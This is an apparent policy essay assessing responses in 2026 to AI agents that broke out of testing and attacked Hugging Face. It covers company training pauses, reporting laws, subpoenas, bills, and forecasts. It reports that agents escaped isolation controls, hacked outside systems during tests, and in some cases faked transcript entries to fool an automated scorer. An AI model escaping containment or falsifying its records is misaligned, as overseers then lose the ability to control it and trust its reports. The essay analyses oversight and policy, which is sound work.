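Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, no government is known to have placed an enforceable limit on training or releasing AI in response to the break-outs. Companies have voluntarily paused some training, and regulators and prosecutors have demanded documents. The table lists the main responses of 2026 from weakest to strongest.

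| Strength | Response | Planned before July? | Cites the break-outs? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Staff letter on pacing AI, July 28 | Unclear, but the argument is older | No | No |
| Attention | Industry pledge on cyber-defence, August 27 | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Disclosure | OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident reports, from July 21 | No | Yes | Not under US law |
| Disclosure | New York and Illinois reporting laws, from January 2027 | New York's, yes | No | Yes |
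| Voluntary restraint | OpenAI's training pause and hold, August | Partly, under a 2025 policy | Yes, along with a new model's abilities | No |
| Voluntary restraint | Anthropic's first pause, announced around September 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Voluntary restraint | White House accord, late September | Unclear | Unclear | No known penalties |
| Voluntary restraint | Anthropic's six-week delay, November 30 | No sign of it | No | No |
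| Formal inquiry | House Democrats' letter, August 10 | No | Yes | No |
| Formal inquiry | Senator Hawley's investigation, September 10 | No | Yes | Only through subpoenas |
| Formal inquiry | California's subpoena, late September | No | Yes | Yes |
| Formal inquiry | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas, confirmed in October | Unclear | Reportedly | Yes |
| Formal inquiry | European Union's requests for information, October | The powers, yes | Yes | Yes |
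| Binding restraint | House "kill switch" bill, July 23 | Probably, given how fast it appeared | Unveiled two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Not law |
| Binding restraint | Sanders and Casar's bill, September 3 | Unclear | Yes | Not law |

A response can be enforceable without restricting AI development. For instance, OpenAI has to answer a subpoena, but it can keep training models while it does.

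### A letter, a pledge and a poll

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,386 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown.

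The statement does not mention Hugging Face. Its signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to control the results, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI before the attack, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. The attack may well have persuaded more people to sign the statement.

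Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the attack to the pace of AI development. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading proponent of faster AI, so this was at least a change of tone.

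Other companies treated the problem mainly as one of weak defences. Less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open AI tools for defending computer systems. Its members were frustrated that Hugging Face had been unable to use the best American models against the attackers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the alliance mostly as lobbying against limits on open models. On August 27 over 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a non-binding pledge to act together against AI-driven cyberattacks. Neither the alliance nor the pledge would limit the development of the agents.

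Many people were unimpressed by the agents' behaviour. When Platformer's columnist posted about it on the social network Bluesky, some replied that the attack was a marketing stunt, and others that the agents were only repeating hacker stories from their training data. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, investors saw the talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to write rules that would protect them from competitors.

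The September YouGov poll found half of Americans concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", not much more than in earlier polls. In April 2023, two months after Bing's threats, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about the same possibility, and in mid-2025 the figure was 43%. The attack may have raised concern by a few points, but neither earlier poll is recent enough to separate its effect from that of a year of other AI news. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be concerned about it, so these figures don't measure how many people believe it will happen.

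### Prompt and late disclosures

OpenAI published more about the attack than American law required. It disclosed its role a day after discovering it, and by the end of August it had released a technical report and given outside investigators access. It also described incidents in tests run by other organisations. On July 29 Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, told OpenAI that a misconfigured hacking exercise had let the models reach the internet. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, and in one exercise the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

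Later disclosures were slower, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA. After an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to an inbox for general public enquiries. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

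OpenAI disclosed quickly when the victim had already gone public and law enforcement was involved, but slowly when the victim did not know. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, although neither of the victims it reached had noticed anything, which suggests that companies sometimes disclose without being forced to. Still, all of these companies chose for themselves when to disclose and how much to say.

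### Three dismissals at OpenAI

What outsiders learn also depends on whether employees will talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides.

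The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

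Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules covered it. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish a leak even if the leaker meant well. The case still matters for disclosure because METR had helped investigate the July attack and was also due to review Anthropic's incidents. If employees think they could be fired for talking to METR, future investigators will learn less, whatever OpenAI intended.

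### What the law counts as an incident

No federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report a break-out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

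- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

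This law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. OpenAI's agents came close to it. They broke through the controls meant to isolate them, and some faked parts of their own transcripts. ExploitGym was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the fakes that investigators found were aimed at an automated scorer, and fooling a scorer may not count as deceiving the developer. It is also debatable whether the attack showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, as Cotra thinks but many of the critics do not.

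New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met it. A law that applies mainly after people have been killed or injured will miss most warning shots. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, which is much closer to what an early-warning system for AI would need.

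Prosecutors face a similar gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, requires proof that a person intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. When agents act by themselves, it isn't clear who that person is.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, though Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether it had to. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, in their 2026 Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates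 AI Incident Reporting*, think this attack had to be reported but future ones may not.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI explained why it slowed down in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Immediately after the attack, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones and looked for better evidence that the models were behaving as intended.

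The pause was a response to both the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls this level "critical". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate standards for safeguards and security, so the pause was partly the result of an existing commitment. Some safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had already reached the critical level.

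It is debatable whether OpenAI fully kept that promise. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might have critical abilities. It continued some of Astra's training under its strictest security rules and paused a significant number of other tasks until they met the same rules. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The wording required OpenAI to specify safeguards, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether those safeguards were good enough.

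The slowdown took resources from OpenAI, whose new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late May an OpenAI team had noticed agents' messages and unauthorised internet access, but the work continued, so the pause rule addresses one of the mistakes OpenAI made.

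On August 26 OpenAI said the largest run was still on hold, and it does not appear to have announced since whether the run has started. The hold did not delay Astra's release for long, and by early December GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's strongest public model.

Around September 1, Anthropic revealed a pause of its own, having stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two sets of incidents in late July, including the one at the UK AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. It had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security in April, before the break-outs.

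Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". In both cases, the company itself decided when to stop and when to start again, and outsiders mostly learned about it afterwards.

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had publicly agreed by that night. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. This kind of agreement is easy to give, since an executive who supports a slowdown for everyone has not promised to slow down alone.

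Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticized Amodei for comparing METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to regulators' oversight of banks. Karpf pointed out that banks take their regulators seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties, and METR can't impose any. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

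### Anthropic's six-week delay

The flotation went ahead on November 19 and raised $81 billion, more than any other on record. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

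Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If that is true, the delay was not a direct response to the break-outs, though they may have influenced it indirectly. His September essay came out amid the public reaction to them, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, noted that pressure for a slowdown had grown as examples of disobedient models accumulated. His denial also rules out an undisclosed new incident more clearly than it rules out influence from the earlier ones.

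Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The company can therefore keep improving its methods and use them when the run begins.

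Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because losing six weeks may erase much of Anthropic's lead but hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

In the same essay, Anthropic also promises that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. This promise is less conspicuous but could matter more, because the wait would apply to every new frontier model and the delays would add up, as the forecasts below show.

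| Measure | Modelled delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
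| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its figures are not an independent check. It explains that researchers would keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. All these numbers assume that AI will soon greatly speed up AI research, and those for waiting periods also assume that the rule stays in place throughout. Lifland's group wants a full pause, which gives it a reason to find small measures inadequate. But Lifland said that the figure of two to three days was probably slightly too low, and called the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

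The mathematician Olle Häggström criticized Amodei more bluntly. After Amodei's first essay, he compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85, meaning that he now thought Amodei was proposing a much smaller slowdown.

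Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement. Outsiders have no good way to check what Anthropic would have done in November without the delay. The transfer of over 100 people is harder to explain as part of the normal cycle, because those people would otherwise have been making models more capable.

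### Questions and subpoenas

Thirty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI the first formal questions, 23 in all, in a letter on August 10. Their party was in the minority in the House, so they could not subpoena the company. On September 2, Casar called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" and set a deadline of September 15 for full answers, including the agents' logs. No public outcome is known. According to 80,000 Hours, Hawley, a Republican senator, opened his investigation on September 10 and called OpenAI's decision to go on testing in a compromised environment "reckless".

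State officials had more power. Alabama opened an investigation after the attack, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*. In late September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI about incidents involving its models. He said that developers were legally responsible for making sure their models did not carry out cyberattacks, even during testing. This is a bolder reading of the law than Fischer and Presta's and would matter a great deal if a court agreed. Bonta and more than 20 other attorneys general also urged Congress to regulate large AI models, according to Mawson's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026).

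The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the investigation had begun in the summer and the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models. An investigation under ordinary consumer law may therefore constrain AI companies more than the bills written to regulate them. By early December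 the FTC was not known to have imposed any penalty or order.

The timing of Europe's response was partly luck. Under a schedule that legislators had set in 2024, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, less than three weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

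Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation, as does Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). But a spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. The Commission could eventually fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

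It first has to show that the AI Act applies, since the Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the companies' lawyers defeat that argument, European law may cover the most dangerous stage of a model's life, before release and with its safeguards off, less than any other stage.

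### Bills, an accord and a ban in June

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders made the most drastic proposal on September 3, citing the Hugging Face attack. Their bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Neither this bill nor the House "kill switch" bill of July 23 is known to have reached a vote. Both will lapse when a new Congress takes office in January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, observed that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing, so the bills' prospects may improve.

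The new Congress will also have a proposal from inside the industry. In his November essay, Amodei asked for compulsory risk assessments, testing by the government or by organisations it licenses, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. He wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Under his proposal, the government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

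He added that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points but had many other criticisms. Lifland supported much of the list but would rather limit the computing power companies spend on AI research, and thought making the risk very small would probably also take an international agreement.

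President Trump prefers voluntary arrangements. In June he had introduced a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced models and rejected "overly burdensome regulation". In late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to four layers of controls and audits. The name reflects Trump's order that the government use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Fischer and Presta discuss the accord as a form of self-governance and mention no penalties for breaking it.

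The same government had been much tougher a few months earlier. In June it pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. Platformer reported that it also made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release. These restraints were binding, and the government imposed them before the attack on Hugging Face. They applied to models on the market, while the agents that broke out in July were running inside OpenAI, but the limits did hinder Hugging Face's own investigation.

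## How the claim could be tested

Hardly anyone wrote down before the attack on Hugging Face what would count as heeding such a warning, so both sides can find what they expected in the months since. Pessimists can say that no government has limited AI because of the attack, and optimists can point to paused training runs, subpoenas and many bills.

"Warnings will be ignored" has at least three meanings:

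1. No response: companies and governments carry on as before.
2. No binding restraint: they respond, but nobody places an enforceable limit on training or deploying AI.
3. No adequate restraint: somebody may impose a limit, but it does too little to prevent a catastrophe.

A single paused training run refutes "no response", so few serious pessimists would defend it. Refuting "no binding restraint" requires a law, a regulator's order or a court ruling. "No adequate restraint" may be impossible to refute. If survival is the only proof that a restraint was adequate, a pessimist can always say that the catastrophe is still coming. If it does come, nobody may survive to confirm the claim. Even a century of survival wouldn't settle whether the restraint had been adequate, since AI might have turned out easier to align than pessimists feared.

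### A bet from 2022

In 2022, two commenters on Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" tried to turn this disagreement into a bet. One thought an AI might fail so disastrously that governments would stifle the technology with regulation, as they had nuclear power. The other doubted that such an event would get all the known labs to stop research for even one month.

The optimist then considered a catastrophe that quickly and visibly killed at least a million people in or near the developed world, with no doubt that AI was the cause. They were more than 75% confident that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month, and more than 50% confident that it would stop for at least a year.

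The doubter proposed a stake of about $20, and the two began to argue about the terms. The doubter wanted the labs to stop any research that would bring AGI closer. The optimist thought a ban on training or running models above a certain size should be enough, even if theoretical work continued. To settle whether AI was to blame, the optimist suggested requiring the leader of each country with a major lab to say publicly that an unaligned AI had caused the catastrophe. The optimist also saw little point in a formal bet, because its condition was much less than 50% likely to come true within 30 years.

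The bet is more precise than most writing on the subject, but neither person said how soon after the catastrophe the halt had to begin. The bet would also only test what happens after the leaders of the United States and China have all publicly blamed an unaligned AI. By then people would already have recognised the warning, which is a step where many pessimists expect failure.

It also says nothing about an attack in which nobody died.

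### A prediction that could fail

A better test would specify how severe the incident is, which institutions have to respond, what they have to do and by when. It would also allow for what they would have done anyway. For the 2026 break-outs, "no binding restraint" could become this prediction:

*By July 21, 2027, no legislature, regulator or court in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will have imposed an enforceable limit on training, testing or deploying advanced AI that it would not have imposed without the break-outs.*

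The deadline is a year after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. A year is short for legislation, but many pessimists think a law would have to pass within a few years to help. Someone with longer timelines could reasonably choose a later deadline, as long as they choose it now.

An incident's severity affects how strongly the response counts for or against the claim. If governments impose a limit after an attack that killed nobody, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because they would presumably do at least as much after a massacre. If they impose none, that would be weaker evidence for the claim, because they might still act after something worse. A deadlier test could be a long way off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion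 in damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it does happen, will come by 2035.

### What each outcome would be worth

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose someone thinks the claim is as likely to be true as a rival view that governments do act on clear warnings, but slowly. Suppose also that the chance of a binding restraint within the year is 5% if the claim is true and 40% if the rival view is.

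The chance that the year ends without a restraint is 95% if the claim is true and 60% if the rival is true. If the two start out equally likely, a year without a restraint raises the probability of the claim to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. A restraint during the year lowers it to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. The same method works for other observations.

| Observation | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
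|---|---|---|---|
| A binding restraint within a year | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| No binding restraint within a year | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| No binding restraint in the first five months | 98% | 83% | 54% |
| A Senate hearing within six months | 95% | 99% | 49% |

Our forecaster would change their estimate much more if a restraint were adopted than if none were, because even on the rival view there would probably be none within a year. The third row assumes that a restraint is equally likely to be adopted in any month. Laws usually take longer to pass than this implies, so the lack of one by December is probably even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

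The event in the last row did happen. On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI". According to Liu, Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify, and Senator Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. The hearing may have been useful, but it is almost no evidence for or against the claim, because hearings take little effort, senators like holding them, and one is likely after an attack like this under both views. The absence of a hearing would have been more informative. By the same figures, it would have raised the probability of the claim from 50% to about 83%.

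### Restraints that would have come anyway

The order that took Anthropic's best models off the market came on June 12, 2026, more than three weeks before the agents built the message board that led to the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to the models.

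If the same order had come six weeks later, nearly everyone would have credited the attack on Hugging Face.

The Forecasting Research Institute provides a rough baseline. It surveyed its experts between May 19 and June 10, before the attack. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. That is about 11% to 17% a year, depending on whether "by 2028" means the end of that year or its start. (The June order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.)

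A test that counted every restraint, whatever its cause, would therefore be much weaker. Even a firm believer in the claim would have to put the chance of a restraint within the year at perhaps 15% instead of 5%. If the rival's figure stayed at 40%, a restraint would lower the claim's probability only from 50% to about 27%.

Congress was also already working on AI legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had ready by June 4. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from the most advanced developers. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that its sponsors had taken it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act,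 so it may not have been a response to the attack, despite the timing.

The federal scheme for testing AI models is voluntary and began before the attack, but a careless scorer could even more easily mistake it for a binding response. The White House finalised it in August, a month after the attack, and still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But President Trump had already set up voluntary testing in an executive order in early June. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gave the government no power to block a launch.

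One way to isolate an incident's effect is to look for what it added to an existing plan. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add AI containment rules to the act because of the attack. If the act passes without those rules, most of the credit belongs to the people who were drafting it before July. If it passes with them, the attack probably made at least that much difference. This comparison is imperfect because the attack could also help the original bill pass, but it is much better than looking only at the date a bill became law.

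### What the forecasting questions measure

Forecasting sites already host questions with strict rules about what counts. The best-known questions cover whether the United States will regulate AI by a certain date, but not its reasons for doing so.

The prediction market Polymarket has a question on whether the U.S. will enact an AI safety bill by December 31, 2026. According to a copy of the market, BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2025), the answer is yes if a federal law forbids certain AI systems, limits how developers train them, bans some uses or requires human oversight. This is a fairly good definition of a binding restraint, but too broad for our purpose. A law that banned AI from customer service would count, although it would have nothing to do with agents breaking into other people's computers.

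The market's price is not much help either. It was 27% in May and, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, 9% in early June. Total trading rose by less than $1,500 between the two readings. When so little money can move the price by 18 points, a change after an incident could easily be noise.

Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a similar question from the exchange Kalshi at 32% in March. That question requires an act of Congress, so a law that only banned exporting language models to one country would count, but the Commerce Department's June order would not have counted, even though it took two leading models off the market. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* also counts executive orders. Its 820 forecasters put the chance for 2026 at 21% in late July, just after OpenAI's disclosure.

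The most useful kind of question asks for two forecasts, one assuming an incident and one assuming none. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports an early attempt. Participants gave a 10% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used in training runs by 2025, and a 30% chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. Their usual reason for the higher figure was that a warning shot could win support for policies that had seemed too extreme.

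The workshop's participants thought a warning could triple the chance of a restraint, but they still expected no restraint 70% of the time. Critics of the unheeded-warning claim only have to believe that warnings make restraint more likely, even if most warnings fail.

The numbers deserve little weight. Only five or six people answered a typical question. The workshop also counted a disaster as a moderate catastrophe only if it made at least one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council express concern, so disasters that governments completely ignored would not count. The forecasters also underestimated what could happen without a disaster. They gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered this in October 2023, five months after the report, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

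### Hidden incidents and dependent cases

A test can only use disclosed incidents. If companies hide the ones that would embarrass them most, the public record will contain too few ignored warnings, because outsiders can't respond to incidents they never hear about. The record can also contain too many if journalists become interested in AI agents and start reporting minor failures.

Public databases of AI failures are incomplete and, like the count of complaints on X, have no total to compare the reports with. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an empty record as "absence of evidence". Self-driving cars are a rare exception, because California makes companies that test them report every collision and also records how far the cars drive. Without such rules, reports arrive late, with an average delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving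 incidents known from the media.

If reports of break-outs take that long to appear, some break-outs from last summer are only now about to become public. A scorer should therefore measure response time from the date an incident becomes public, and separately list cases that a company knew about and kept quiet. Those cases are evidence about whether the company heeded its own warnings, but not about how Congress responds to warnings.

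The cases are also few and not independent. If three independent incidents each passed a year without a binding restraint, the figures of 95% and 60% would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to about 80%. But the break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic came to light within a few months of each other, under one president and one Congress, and a single law could address all of them. They are closer to one case than to three, which leaves the probability near 61%. Fifty similar incidents in the same year would add little more.

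A prediction can also change what it predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book to persuade people to act. If legislators read that governments will ignore the next warning and decide to prove the book wrong, the forecast fails in the way Yudkowsky and Soares hoped. Campaigners might instead believe the forecast and give up, which would help make it true. Nobody can remove this effect, but a scorer should still count the forecast as wrong if governments heed a warning partly because pessimists pressed them to.

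### How to judge adequacy in advance

A pessimist can make "no adequate restraint" testable by naming a standard that people could check before any catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers Peter Barnett (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) and Scher, comes close. It calls for a global halt to frontier AI development until researchers have good reason to think it can safely resume, which could take decades. It proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt AI development if they ever decide to.

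The halt makes a poor test because almost nobody expects it. In early 2025, forecasters gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on January 1, 2028, according to a list of questions shown with *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*.

The Off Switch is a better standard because people could check whether governments know where the large clusters of AI chips are and could shut them down, and whether other countries have agreed to do the same. Someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous might also support it. Barnett and Scher argue that the ability to stop should be uncontroversial even if the decision to stop is not.

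Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a lower threshold for what counts as an incident. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would record why it thinks the model does not threaten national security. It would then have to report, within 24 hours, any event that weakened those reasons. A government agency could investigate and order every relevant developer to fix the problem. This would catch near misses that most current laws leave out. But Ortega designed the scheme for models already in public use, so it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, where an unreleased model did most of the damage.

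Choosing a standard does not fully solve the problem. A pessimist may think the Off Switch is necessary but not sufficient. Its absence would then support the claim, but the pessimist could dismiss its arrival. For the test to be fair, they would have to say now how much its arrival would lower their estimate of the risk.

### The score for 2026

The claim that the attack drew no response is false. Companies paused training, and regulators issued subpoenas. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, though some would help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). At least a few were plainly reactions to the attack, such as one that would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

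The pauses are the most surprising part of the record. In mid-2025, the 85 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of the three companies would announce before 2026 a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size. None did. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic do not exactly fit the question, and both were short, but anyone who expected companies to ignore warnings completely would not have predicted them.

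The claim of "no binding restraint" has held so far. On the illustrative figures, nearly five months without one raise its probability from 50% to about 54%, which is barely worth mentioning. I would add a little for the June order, which shows that the US government could withdraw a model from the public almost at once. Slow legislation therefore can't fully explain why no order followed the attack. However, OpenAI had already locked away the main model, so the government had no product to withdraw.

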